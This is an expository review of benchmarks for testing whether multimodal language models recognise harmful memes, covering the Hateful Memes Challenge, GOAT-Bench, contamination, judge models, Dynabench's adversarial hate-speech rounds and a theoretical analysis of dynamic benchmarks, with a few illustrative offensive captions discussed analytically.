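# Adaptive benchmarks for testing whether multimodal language models recognise harmful content

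## Harmful memes and what a test of recognition measures

A multimodal language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers increasingly use such models to detect harmful posts on social media, partly because people cannot inspect everything on the internet (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020, *The Hateful Memes Challenge*). They test how well a model does this with a benchmark, which is a standard collection of test cases, or items, and a rule for scoring the answers. An adaptive benchmark chooses or creates later items based on how the model being tested, called the target model, answered earlier ones. *AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to memes by rewriting their captions in response to a model's answers.

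### What counts as a harmful meme

Limor Shifman, a scholar of digital culture, defined an internet meme as a group of digital items with common features of content, form or stance, which many users circulate, imitate and transform. Work on automatic detection usually deals with a single item, an image with a short text on it. Most of this work uses the definition in *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (Sharma, Alam and colleagues, 2022), which describes a harmful meme as a unit of image and embedded text that has "the potential to cause harm" to an individual, an organisation, a community or society at large. The survey sorts such memes into hate, offence, propaganda, harassment and cyberbullying, violence, and self-inflicted harm.

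The wording comes almost unchanged from Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021). *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* counts defamation, emotional disturbance and damage to property among the harms. It uses "harmful" more broadly than "hateful", which covers only attacks on people for an attribute such as religion, gender or nationality. A harmful meme can have any target. One of the paper's examples likens American news organisations to China, suggesting that they censor heavily. The paper classes this meme as harmful to the broadcasters, but neither hateful nor offensive. A definition this broad includes a good deal of political satire.

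The definition also leaves open whose view of the harm should count. It covers potential harm, yet the instructions that Pramanick and colleagues gave their annotators required that a meme be intended to harm, openly or implicitly. A thoughtless joke could therefore be harmful under the definition but not under the instructions. *DISARM* (2022), a study of the people and groups that harmful memes target, describes online harm as extremely subjective, since what distresses one person may not trouble another. Any benchmark in this field therefore depends on somebody's judgement of what is harmful, and a model's answer can be marked wrong because it differs from that judgement.

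Memes are also hard to classify because the harm may be in neither the text nor the image alone. Kiela and colleagues give the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. The sentence alone is a compliment, and the picture alone just shows an animal. A viewer who sees both recognises the skunk, recalls that skunks stink, and applies this to the "you" of the caption. A system given only the text or only the image has no evidence of the insult. If roses replace the skunk, the insult disappears. The same researchers call this kind of harmless near-twin a benign confounder.

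### One idea in two wordings

A meme about an imaginary people, the Freedonians, could pair a photograph of empty shop shelves with the caption "Freedonians steal everything" or with "The Freedonian tour bus just left". Both versions convey the idea that Freedonians are thieves. The first caption states it outright and would be an insult over any photograph, or without one. The second contains no hostile word, and over a photograph of an empty car park it would be a plain report. Over the empty shelves it becomes an accusation, because the viewer infers that a crowd of visitors has just left and the goods are gone, then draws on a stereotype about foreigners to conclude that the visitors stole them.

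An item's surface expression is its wording and visible cues, as distinct from the harmful idea it conveys. The two captions share an idea but differ in surface expression. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between incivility, which is a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance, which is content that attacks groups or identities. Both shelf memes are intolerant, but only the first is uncivil. A caption such as "Whoever emptied these shelves is an idiot" would be uncivil but not intolerant. For memes meant as jokes, *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy et al., 2026) distinguishes explicit harm, which is visible at once, for instance through profanity or graphic imagery, from implicit harm, which takes semantic understanding and cultural context to decode. Real memes also contain cues like the tour bus. Sharma and colleagues mention the triple parentheses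 that antisemitic users put around a name, which mean nothing to a reader who does not know the code.

A caption's wording cannot always be clearly separated from its idea. A generous viewer could take the second caption to mean that the tourists bought a lot, and a model that offers this reading is not obviously wrong. Anyone who makes a caption milder has to check that it still conveys the harmful idea.

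The reason for changing captions at all is to find a model's knowledge boundary. The term comes from research on factual knowledge, where the wording of a question can decide whether a model answers it correctly. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal account. Let *k* be a piece of knowledge and *Q* the set of questions that test for it. For each question *q* in *Q*, let *P*(*q*) be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and choose a threshold ε above one half. Then there are three cases:

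- *k* is prompt-agnostic if *P*(*q*) > ε for every *q* in *Q*;
- *k* is unanswerable if *P*(*q*) < ε for every *q* in *Q*;
- *k* is prompt-sensitive if neither condition holds.

Under this paper's definition, *k* is inside the model's boundary if at least one wording produces a correct output. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), also defines a stricter "outward" boundary, which requires a correct output for every wording tested. The cases most relevant to content moderation fall between these two boundaries, because the people who post harmful memes choose the wording. From here on, "knowledge boundary" means this region between harmful content that a model reliably understands and content that it does not.

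If a model explains the first shelf meme but finds nothing wrong with the second, the idea behind them falls in that region for that model. If it misses both, it may not know the stereotype or may have misread the photograph, and two items are too few to tell which. The analogy with factual questions is also loose. Two phrasings of a factual question ask for the same fact, but the milder caption requires an inference that the blunt one does not, so a model may miss it because of weak reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

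### Four abilities under one name

"Recognising harmful content" can refer to several abilities, and a model may have one of them without the others.

Labelling is the simplest to test. The model receives the shelf meme and answers "harmful" or "harmless", and a program compares the answer with the label that annotators chose. Because a label gives no reasons, a model might call the tour bus meme harmful on the grounds that empty shelves suggest a famine, and the program would mark the answer correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines models' written justifications alongside their labels. It treats a correct label with a faulty reason as a distinct kind of failure, which an accuracy figure would count as a success.

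Explaining is the ability to state what makes the item harmful. Here the model would have to say that the caption and the photograph together accuse Freedonian tourists of theft. This is much better evidence of understanding, but the question "why is this meme harmful?" gives away that the meme is harmful, and a fluent model can produce a plausible objection to almost any picture. A test made up only of harmful memes cannot show whether a model is doing this.

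Benchmarks therefore need a separate test of whether models leave harmless items unflagged. A model that flags everything will catch every harmful meme but be useless as a moderator. The most informative harmless items, such as the tour bus caption over the empty car park or the shelves with the caption "Freedonian bakery opens Monday", closely resemble harmful ones. Chowdhury and colleagues have a category for models that flag innocent content merely because it contains a sensitive word, such as one about race or religion. Herrmann and colleagues warn that a system which confuses tone with content can make both kinds of error, removing rude but legitimate disagreement and allowing politely worded intolerance. How much each error matters is a value judgement that affects the choice of metric. Sharshar and colleagues, for example, emphasise recall, the share of harmful items that a model catches,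 because they consider a missed harm the more serious mistake.

Responding safely to a harmful request is also different from recognising a harmful meme. If a user asks for ten more captions like "Freedonians steal everything", the safe response is to decline. A model may decline because of the word "steal" without having understood any meme, while another may understand the meme and still write the captions. Models can also be over-cautious and refuse harmless requests, so *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) measures this over-refusal separately from the refusal of harmful requests.

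These abilities are hard to separate when a model refuses to discuss a hateful meme that a researcher has asked it to assess. The refusal may be safe behaviour, but it does not show whether the model recognised the meme as hateful. Google's Gemini models returned empty responses to some of Sharshar and colleagues' items because of content restrictions, and the researchers counted each empty response as a verdict of "harmful". They call this choice conservative, but it credits the model with recognition it did not show on harmful items and records a false alarm on harmless ones.

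### Static, dynamic and adaptive benchmarks

A static benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of items. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as three components: the prompts, the expected outputs, and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. In a dynamic benchmark, the items change over time. An adaptive benchmark is a dynamic benchmark in which the target model's answers guide the changes.

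For the shelf meme, a static benchmark would present one or both captions in the same form to every model, without changing them over time. A dynamic benchmark that works by a fixed rule might translate the caption or move the text to another part of the picture, regardless of the model's earlier answers. An adaptive benchmark would begin with "Freedonians steal everything" and, once the model had explained that correctly, try "The Freedonian tour bus just left". The adaptive benchmark comes closest to finding the point at which a particular model stops understanding the meme. However, two models may be given different captions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

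Much of the interest in dynamic benchmarks stems from contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Researchers publish benchmarks online and developers train models on text from the web, so a model may have been trained on the test questions, in which case its score overstates its ability. Chen and colleagues distinguish exact contamination, where the training data contain the test item itself, from syntactic contamination, where they contain a superficially altered version, such as one with different punctuation or synonyms. They count both as contamination, though they note that researchers dispute whether the syntactic kind qualifies.

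*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes dynamic benchmarks as sources of fresh or modified items that are certain to be absent from the training data. That claim is reasonable for material that appeared after the model's training ended, but weaker for a light rewrite of an old item. If a model has memorised "Freedonians steal everything" with its label, adding an exclamation mark changes very little. The tour bus caption is a more thorough change, but the model may still have seen the photograph.

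Saturation is the other common complaint about fixed tests. Wang and colleagues explain that when a benchmark is too easy, pass rates approach 100 per cent and models of quite different ability receive nearly the same score. The same happens at the bottom of the scale when a benchmark is too hard. Once every model can explain the blunt shelf meme, that item no longer separates one model from another, although the milder one still might. Harmful memes also change in a way that the subject matter of a mathematics test does not. Sharma and colleagues observe that they evolve quickly in response to new events and to malicious users trying to evade detection systems. A fixed collection can therefore be out of date even if it is free of contamination and hard enough to separate models.

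Labels are easy to score, but explanations have to be read, and human readers are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a judge model, a second model that grades or compares the target model's answers. The judge usually also receives a reference answer to grade against. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), a study of hateful-meme detection, the judge is GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It compares the target's reasoning with an explanation written by a person and awards up to 10 points, where 9 or 10 means that the reasoning captures all the key points and 0 means that it is completely wrong or unrelated. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) instead scores informativeness, readability, soundness and persuasiveness separately from 1 to 5. The choice of scale matters because a clearly written explanation that accuses the wrong people should score badly under the 10-point scheme but can still get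 full marks for readability under the other.

When a model judges the answers, its own weaknesses can affect the scores. *ExPO-HM* lists three concerns: whether others can reproduce the scores, how far the scores depend on the wording of the judge's instructions, and what happens when the developer withdraws the judge. A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own, so *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses several judges from different model families. A more basic worry with memes is that a judge that fails to recognise the connection between the tour bus and the shelves may mark down a target model that does recognise it. A good reference answer is the main protection against this.

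## Fixed collections: the Hateful Memes Challenge and GOAT-Bench

Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge of 2020 is a static benchmark in which models only have to label each meme. It tests only for hate, and many of its memes have a nearly identical but harmless counterpart in the same collection. GOAT-Bench, from 2024, combines part of it with five other datasets.

### How Facebook built the challenge

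Kiela and colleagues started from more than a million images that people in the United States had posted in public social media groups. Removing duplicates and non-memes left 162,000. Annotators kept those with English text and without forbidden material such as calls to violence. The researchers also dropped memes containing slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. This left about 46,000 candidates.

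Facebook wanted a collection that it could legally share, so annotators searched the stock-photo agency Getty Images for replacement pictures. If they found a picture that preserved the meaning of the original meme, they put the original caption over it. Otherwise, they discarded the meme. The items are therefore reconstructions rather than memes that people posted.

Other annotators, each with four hours of training, rated the new memes as hateful, not hateful or uncertain. The majority rating decided the label, and experts settled serious disagreements. Insulting a celebrity did not count as hate unless the insult concerned a protected attribute such as race or religion. Attacking a terrorist organisation did not count either, but equating one with an ethnic group did. The finished collection has 10,000 memes, and annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each.

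### Benign confounders

For every meme rated hateful, annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or text that would make it harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the skunk meme harmless, and so does changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives a hateful example from the challenge, in which a man in traditional dress appears with a caption containing the word "blast". The picture makes the reader think of an explosion, which turns the meme into a racist stereotype. If the picture showed friends dancing at a party, the same word would just mean a good time.

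A system that uses only the text receives the same input for the original meme and the version with a new picture, so it gives both the same answer and gets one wrong. A system that uses only the picture has the same problem when the text changes. To get all three versions right, a system has to combine the text and the picture.

The search for confounders also revealed which memes had a picture or text that was hateful on its own. If no new caption could make a meme harmless, its picture was hateful. If no new picture could make it harmless, the text was probably hateful, though the annotators may have missed a suitable picture. Almost all the memes of this type had hateful text.

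The main test set contains a tenth of the collection, and half of its memes are hateful. Memes that are hateful only when picture and text are combined make up 40 per cent of the set, and memes whose picture or text is hateful on its own make up 10 per cent. Harmless versions of hateful memes make up another 40 per cent, half with a new picture and half with a new text, and the last 10 per cent are unrelated harmless memes. If every meme with a new picture has its hateful original in the test set, a text-only system must get one of each pair wrong, because both have the same text. It therefore loses 20 points but could in principle reach 80 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

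The text-only baseline scored 62.80 per cent and the picture-only baselines about 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best baseline, a version of the image-and-text model VisualBERT, scored 69.47 per cent. A separate group of trained annotators scored 84.7 per cent.

Facebook then ran a competition on a second, "unseen" test set of 2,000 memes. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers included harmless confounders chosen because VisualBERT misclassified them. One model's mistakes therefore helped shape the test set, which did not change afterwards. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry, reports that the competition drew 3,173 participants. Meta AI's announcement of the winners lists the use of outside knowledge among their methods,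 including labels from public object-detection software.

### GOAT-Bench

The systems of 2020 needed training on labelled memes before they could classify any. Later multimodal models can answer questions about a meme without such training, and *GOAT-Bench* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests them on 6,626 memes in five tasks. The model receives each meme's picture and text and has to say whether the meme is hateful, misogynistic, offensive, sarcastic or harmful, depending on the task.

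| Question | Source | Memes | Labelled "yes" | GPT-4V, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful? | Hateful Memes Challenge, "unseen" set | 2,000 | 750 | 71.28 |
| Misogynistic? | MAMI | 1,000 | 500 | 80.79 |
| Offensive? | MultiOFF | 743 | 305 | 61.34 |
| Sarcastic? | MSD | 1,820 | 910 | 75.08 |
| Harmful? | Harm-C and Harm-P | 1,063 | 444 | 62.96 |

MAMI contains 11,000 memes, half of which are misogynistic, meaning that they shame, stereotype or objectify women or depict violence against them. HarM consists of Harm-C, on COVID-19, and Harm-P, on US politics, each with about 3,000 memes. Its annotators distinguished "very harmful" from "somewhat harmful" memes, but GOAT-Bench merges the two categories. *AdamMeme* later took the memes it rewrites from the Hateful Memes Challenge, HarM and MAMI. MultiOFF covers the 2016 US presidential election, and MSD consists of English-language tweets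 with pictures.

Sarcasm is an odd thing to include in GOAT-Bench, since a sarcastic remark can be friendly. More than a quarter of the benchmark therefore tests something other than whether a model recognises harm, and those results count towards the overall score.

Lin and colleagues prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" items and the "no" items. It helps to reveal when a model gives practically the same answer every time, which on a balanced set produces a macro-F1 of about 33 per cent. CogVLM, an open model, scored 33 per cent on the sarcasm task, although its accuracy was 50 per cent.

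OpenAI's GPT-4V led the eleven models in the first round of tests with an overall macro-F1 of 70.29 per cent. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, came second with 61.14. The researchers later added newer models, including GPT-4o, which scored 70.74, almost no improvement on GPT-4V. Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-4V's score by about one point and lowered LLaVA-1.5's by slightly more.

One of GPT-4V's errors shows the kind of inference the memes require. The caption is a complaint that the gas bill is getting expensive, and the picture shows Adolf Hitler. GPT-4V described a person looking through documents and interpreted the meme as an ordinary joke about household costs. It got full credit for calling another meme misogynistic, although it did not explain that the word "respect" labelled a gun.

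### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SGoT-R1*, report the highest of the recent scores below. Their system's 84.5 per cent on the Hateful Memes Challenge almost equals the human figure of 2020. They had a model explain each meme from the point of view of simulated users in ten occupational groups, merged the explanations, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the merged reasoning and the label. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor*, by Lang, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes ALARM, a system that uses no human labels. It separates out the memes on which a model is most confident, compares similar harmful and harmless ones, and derives written guidelines for the rest. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *EVL-MCoT*, generated arguments for and against each meme being hateful and trained a classifier on them.

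| Study | Test memes | Its best system, accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Su and colleagues | 1,000 | 84.5 | 68.8 |
| Lang and colleagues | 500 | 75.8 | 66.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | "unseen" set | 75.57 | 65.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,000, "unseen" set | none of their own | 71.7 |

The four figures for GPT-4o differ by almost seven points, although all the memes come from the same challenge. The test sets and instructions differ; Lang and colleagues, for instance, gave the model labelled examples. The balance between hateful and harmless memes also matters. In the "unseen" set, 1,250 of the 2,000 memes are harmless, so a program that always answers "not hateful" scores 62.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's 65.0 is only 2.5 points higher. On the balanced set of 1,000, the same program would score 50 per cent.

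GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to the general-purpose models of 2026. SGoT-R1's result is not directly comparable with human performance, because the system trained on 8,500 labelled memes from the challenge, while the annotators had only a few hours of instruction.

### What a fixed set does well

If researchers test two models on the same memes with the same instructions, a difference in their scores cannot be due to one model receiving easier memes. Lin and colleagues could therefore observe that LLaVA-1.5 beat GPT-4V at recognising harmful memes, while GPT-4V was far better at recognising misogyny.

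A fixed set also gives people time to choose the labels carefully. An expert checked every meme in Facebook's test set. Even so, agreement among the original annotators was only moderate, at 68.4 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. The separate group that labelled the test set disagreed with the official label on about 15 per cent of the memes. Some of these cases may be annotators' slips, some may be wrong labels, and some may be memes on which reasonable people differ, but the accuracy figure does not separate them. A model that scored well above 85 per cent would probably have learned some habits of the people who labelled the collection, as well as how to recognise hate.

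GOAT-Bench's check on its labels is less convincing. Lin and colleagues had one linguist re-evaluate the memes and report keeping only those where the linguist agreed with the original label. Yet three of the five tasks contain exactly as many memes as the sets they came from: the competition's 2,000, the 1,000 in MAMI's test set and all 743 in MultiOFF. At the disagreement rate in Facebook's own test, a new reader would have rejected about 300 of the 2,000. The linguist may have seen the existing labels and tended to accept them, or the filter may have applied to only some of the datasets.

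The third advantage is the inclusion of harmless items. GOAT-Bench has 3,717 memes labelled "no", enough to expose a model that flags everything. GPT-4V flagged one of them, in which a stern-looking man expects a country that has let him in to change for the sake of his beliefs. The model called this a stereotype about immigrants. Lin and colleagues see this as a bias towards flagging content about certain groups, Muslims in particular. However, GPT-4V's reading is not absurd, and the label may be wrong. A label in a fixed set also reflects a single rule about what counts as harmful, whereas SingGuard-Bench, a later benchmark, varies the rule.

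### Contamination

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models probably had not seen GOAT-Bench's memes in training. For the open models, they rely on the published descriptions of the training data, which do not include these memes. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4V works, so for that model they reason that leakage would have produced disproportionately high scores.

This argument relies on scores and does not measure leakage directly. A model may have seen the memes without their labels, or only some of the memes, and this might raise its score from 65 to 70 per cent without arousing suspicion. The argument about open models is better, but it depends on how completely their training data is described. LLaVA-1.5, for example, combines an existing image model with an existing language model, so a check would have to cover the training data of both.

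Facebook's method offered some protection at first because the reconstructed memes were new in 2020, although their captions were not. Researchers have been able to download the collection since then. GOAT-Bench leaves out Facebook's pictures for licensing reasons and directs users to the original source, which may limit casual copying. The label "unseen" means only that participants had not seen that test set in 2020. Yang and colleagues' system scored 75.88 per cent on the older test set and 75.57 on the "unseen" one, but both sets could have been in a model's training data. A more direct test would compare accuracy on the published memes with accuracy on fresh reconstructions of the same jokes.

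### Ageing

Some of these collections cover dated subjects, such as the pandemic in Harm-C and a 2016 election in MultiOFF. The effect on their value as tests is less clear. The training data of a model built years after an election can include a great deal of text explaining it, so the old memes may have become easier. A high score would then be a poor guide to how well the model handles memes about last week's news.

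Lang and colleagues argue that systems trained on labelled memes cope badly with new ones. To test this, they gave two rival systems labelled memes from MAMI and tested them on the Hateful Memes Challenge, then did the reverse. ALARM outperformed both rivals in each direction. But the two collections differ in whom they target and how they define harm, so the experiment measures transfer between topics more than the effect of time. ALARM also had an advantage, because it derived its guidelines from the unlabelled test memes, while its rivals had only examples from the other dataset. An effect of ageing is plausible, but a proper test would need memes from successive years, labelled under one definition.

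### Accuracy from surface cues

There is much better evidence that systems can score well without understanding how the picture and text work together. Wang, Su and colleagues report results for systems that receive only the picture or only the text. The first row of the table is calculated from the number of harmful and harmless memes in each test set.

| Accuracy (%) | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
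|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner answer | 50.0 | 65.0 | 51.3 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 57.1 | 70.2 | 80.1 |
| Image-Region (picture only) | 52.3 | 68.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o, without training on memes | 68.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| SGoT-R1 | 84.5 | 89.0 | 91.3 |

On Harm-P, a small language model given only a meme's text classifies four in five memes correctly, beating GPT-4o by 17 points. The likely reason is that it could learn from Harm-P's training set which captions the annotators tended to call harmful, rather than that it understands American politics better. GPT-4o was not trained on that set. On the Hateful Memes Challenge, the same approach is only slightly better than guessing, which is strong evidence that the benign confounders keep models from succeeding on text alone.

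Sometimes, however, a model succeeds from the text alone because the text itself is harmful. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Detection of Chinese Harmful Memes*, collected 12,000 memes from Chinese platforms. Of these, 3,827 were harmful, including 2,192 in which the text was harmful by itself. Facebook removed slurs and added near-twins, which makes its collection a harder test of combining picture and text but less like what a moderator sees. A high text-only score on Harm-P may reflect openly hostile captions as well as accidental patterns in the data, and the accuracy figures cannot separate the two.

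Gains from training on labels are similarly ambiguous. Wang, Su and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, from 55.5 to 85.9 per cent on Harm-P just by training it on the dataset's labels. The model may have learned how the annotators distinguished harmful memes from harmless ones, which is legitimate, or which politicians and phrases usually appeared in memes labelled "harmful".

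Benign confounders can themselves introduce a cue. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that in most cases the annotators had made a hateful meme harmless by replacing its caption with a description of the picture. A system could then treat any caption that matches its picture as harmless. It would do well on these items without recognising hate, but it would miss a hateful meme with a descriptive caption. The paper does not measure how much accuracy systems gain this way.

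Other studies examine which memes detectors misclassify. Lang and colleagues found that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right more often when its confidence was higher. They interpret the high-confidence memes as explicit and the rest as subtle. This fits the idea that models recognise explicit hate more easily, but nobody labelled the memes as explicit or subtle independently of the model, and its confidence may be low for other reasons, such as a blurred picture.

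Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know what you MEME!*, classified memes by their visual composition. They combined test memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge and HarMeme, a collection mostly about COVID-19, and removed repeated and unreadable ones, which left 1,000. Detectors caught more than half of the harmful memes that consisted of a single picture, but on average 35.18 per cent of those made from several. Whether the picture was a photograph, a drawing or a screenshot made little difference.

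The result for stitched memes is direct evidence of a weakness that an overall score hides. It does not prove that the layout is the cause, since stitched memes may also cover harder subjects. To find out, researchers would have to present the same joke in one panel and in several. The comparison also measures only recall, not false alarms on harmless stitched memes.

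## People searching for a model's mistakes: hate speech on Dynabench

Researchers can look for a model's weaknesses while they are still collecting items, rather than sorting a finished collection by type as Zhuang and colleagues did. People write new items and watch how the model answers. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source website for this. It works as an adaptive benchmark in which people, rather than software, decide what to try next.

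### How a round works

A round begins with a target model, ideally one of the best available. An annotator writes an item, labels it and immediately sees the model's answer. If the answer matches the label, the annotator can change the wording and try again. If it doesn't, other people check the item, because the annotator may have chosen the wrong label. The researchers then retrain the model on the new items, and in the next round annotators look for mistakes in the retrained version.

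Kiela and colleagues measure progress by the validated error rate, which is the number of mistakes that other people have confirmed divided by the number of items entered. A model with fewer weaknesses should have a lower rate, but the rate also depends on how well the annotators find them, and annotators improve with practice.

Dynabench opened with four tasks, all in English and text-only. They included hate speech detection and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text follows from another.

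### Four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports on the hate-speech task. Twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four months, 54 per cent of them hateful. The dataset contains no images, so it cannot test whether a model combines a caption with a picture. It also covers only hate, while some of the meme datasets cover a wider range of harm.

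The target model in every round was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained to classify text as hateful or not hateful. The researchers trained the first version on 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets. In round 1, annotators tried whatever they thought might fool the model. In round 2, the researchers gave them a list of known weaknesses to exploit. In rounds 3 and 4, the annotators took ideas from real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially. In round 4, each annotator also focused on one target group, such as Muslims or women.

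From round 2 onwards, half the entries were existing ones changed as little as possible to reverse the label. For example, an annotator might change the target of an attack from black people to the local council. These entries serve the same purpose as the benign confounders in the Hateful Memes Challenge. The annotators wrote them without seeing the model's answers.

| Round | Entries | Error rate, all (%) | Error rate, hateful (%) | Error rate, harmless (%) | Agreement on labels (alpha) |
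|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 54.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 | not given |
| 2 | 9,996 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 38.9 | 0.815 |
| 3 | 9,950 | 27.8 | 35.1 | 20.5 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 10,152 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 23.7 | 0.52 |

Alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but its maximum here is 1 rather than 100. The paper's text swaps the figures for hateful and harmless entries, but only the order shown here fits the entry counts for round 1.

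The overall error rate halved, but this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The near-twins changed the mix of entries after round 1. Between rounds 2 and 3, the error rate fell on harmless entries but rose on hateful ones as annotators turned to subtler material.

Comparing the models on the same entries is more informative. On the test set from round 4, the first model had a macro-F1 of 60.91 per cent and the last one 75.97, even though annotators had written many of those entries to make the last model misclassify them. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 entries, rose from 60 to 95 per cent. Vidgen and colleagues caution that the suite is not fully independent, because the weak points they listed for round 2 resemble those HateCheck tests.

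Across all rounds for which annotators recorded the type of hate, the target models misclassified 18.2 per cent of threats but 46.4 per cent of entries showing "animosity", meaning implicit or subtle abuse. Unlike in Lang and colleagues' study, people had labelled the subtle entries as subtle. The result supports the idea that models miss mild wording more often than blunt wording, but it does not isolate the effect of wording, because the threats and the subtle entries also express different ideas.

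### Checking the labels

In round 1, a second annotator checked each entry. Experts reviewed the 1,011 entries marked as incorrect, and the researchers excluded 385 entries because they were so wrong. From round 2, three to five people checked each original entry that the model had misclassified, and one person checked each near-twin. An expert again reviewed disputed cases.

Agreement fell sharply after round 2, while animosity grew from 15 to 29 per cent of hateful entries. Entries that were hard for the model were apparently also hard for people to agree on.

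Some annotators reused sentence patterns and changed only the group mentioned. A model that had learned a pattern could easily classify these entries, so the researchers banned such templates. They also found that models performed substantially worse on entries by people whose writing was not in the training data, so about half of each test set comes from such people.

### A version with pictures

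*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to images. People looked at a picture and tried to find a question about it that a current model would answer wrongly. A wide range of leading models did poorly on the resulting questions. The method evidently works with pictures, but this benchmark tests general visual understanding rather than recognition of hate.

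### Twenty rounds instead of four

Four rounds are too few to show whether the process keeps improving a model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on natural language inference. To make this affordable, it used only ten paragraphs, on subjects such as the life of Michael Faraday. Annotators wrote statements, called hypotheses, that either followed from a paragraph or did not.

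Three groups worked in parallel, each producing 550 hypotheses per round. The first group worked without a model, the second tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. For the Faraday paragraph, someone in the first group wrote that his mother was called Margaret. Someone in the third wrote that he had at least nine uncles or aunts, which requires the reader to count, and the model got it wrong.

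The researchers then trained a copy of the same model on each group's data and tested each copy on about 1,000 hypotheses that experts had written without a model. After four rounds, data from the group without a model gave the best results. By round 20, the copy trained on data from the group with the updated model made 26 per cent fewer errors than the copy trained on data from the group without a model. Its accuracy was 84.4 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for people. Data from the group with the fixed model gave results in between, so some of the benefit comes from having any model to beat.

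Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the data helped only the model that annotators had tried to defeat. They trained ALBERT, a different model, on the same three datasets and obtained accuracies of 83.1, 84.6 and 85.8 per cent. The updated-model data again gave the best result, but by a smaller margin. None of the three datasets gave an advantage on established tests with other source texts. The experiment supports long adversarial collection for training a model on a narrow body of material, at about twice the cost per item.

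### Why retraining can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether such a process must keep improving. Let *D* be the full range of cases that matter, and let *D*₀ be the initial data. Each round *t* has three steps:

1. Researchers train a model *h*ₜ on the current data *D*ₜ, with an error rate on those data of at most ε.
2. Annotators find all the cases in *D* that *h*ₜ gets wrong.
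3. Researchers form the next dataset by mixing *D*₀ with the mistakes of every model so far.

At the end, the models vote on each case. The analysis assumes that a perfect model exists, so zero error is possible in principle.

Suppose *D*₀ matches *D* and each mixture has equal parts. The first model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. Its mistakes make up half of the second dataset, and the second model's error on that dataset is at most ε, so the second model can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of those mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so its error is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε². If ε is 1 per cent, the vote's error is at most 0.11 per cent.

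Further rounds need not bring the error down to zero, because all the models can keep making the same mistake while staying within the permitted error. With ε at 10 per cent, the proof uses 800 cases. Each model gets 20 of them wrong, of which 19 are its own mistakes and one is shared by every model. When annotators add a model's 20 mistakes to the data, the shared case is only a twentieth of what they add. The next model can get it wrong again and still be right on at least 95 per cent of every part of its data. After 20 rounds the proof reuses earlier models without exceeding the limit. Because every model gets the shared case wrong, any weighted vote among them does too, which leaves an error of one in 800, or ε²/8.

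The theorem therefore shows that the process can stall, but not that it always will. Three rounds already achieve an error rate of order ε², and later rounds cannot guarantee a smaller order. They may still remove many mistakes, though, because the gap between 11ε² and ε²/8 is wide. The theorem is compatible with Wallace and colleagues' result, since their model still had an error rate of 15.6 per cent after 20 rounds and had plenty of ordinary mistakes left to correct.

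Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with small models on an image dataset and a language dataset to see whether stalling happens outside the proof. Instead of employing annotators, they gave misclassified items more weight. The average error of the vote levelled off above zero on both datasets, although a perfect score was possible. Runs in which early models shared mistakes in the way the proof describes tended to end with higher error.

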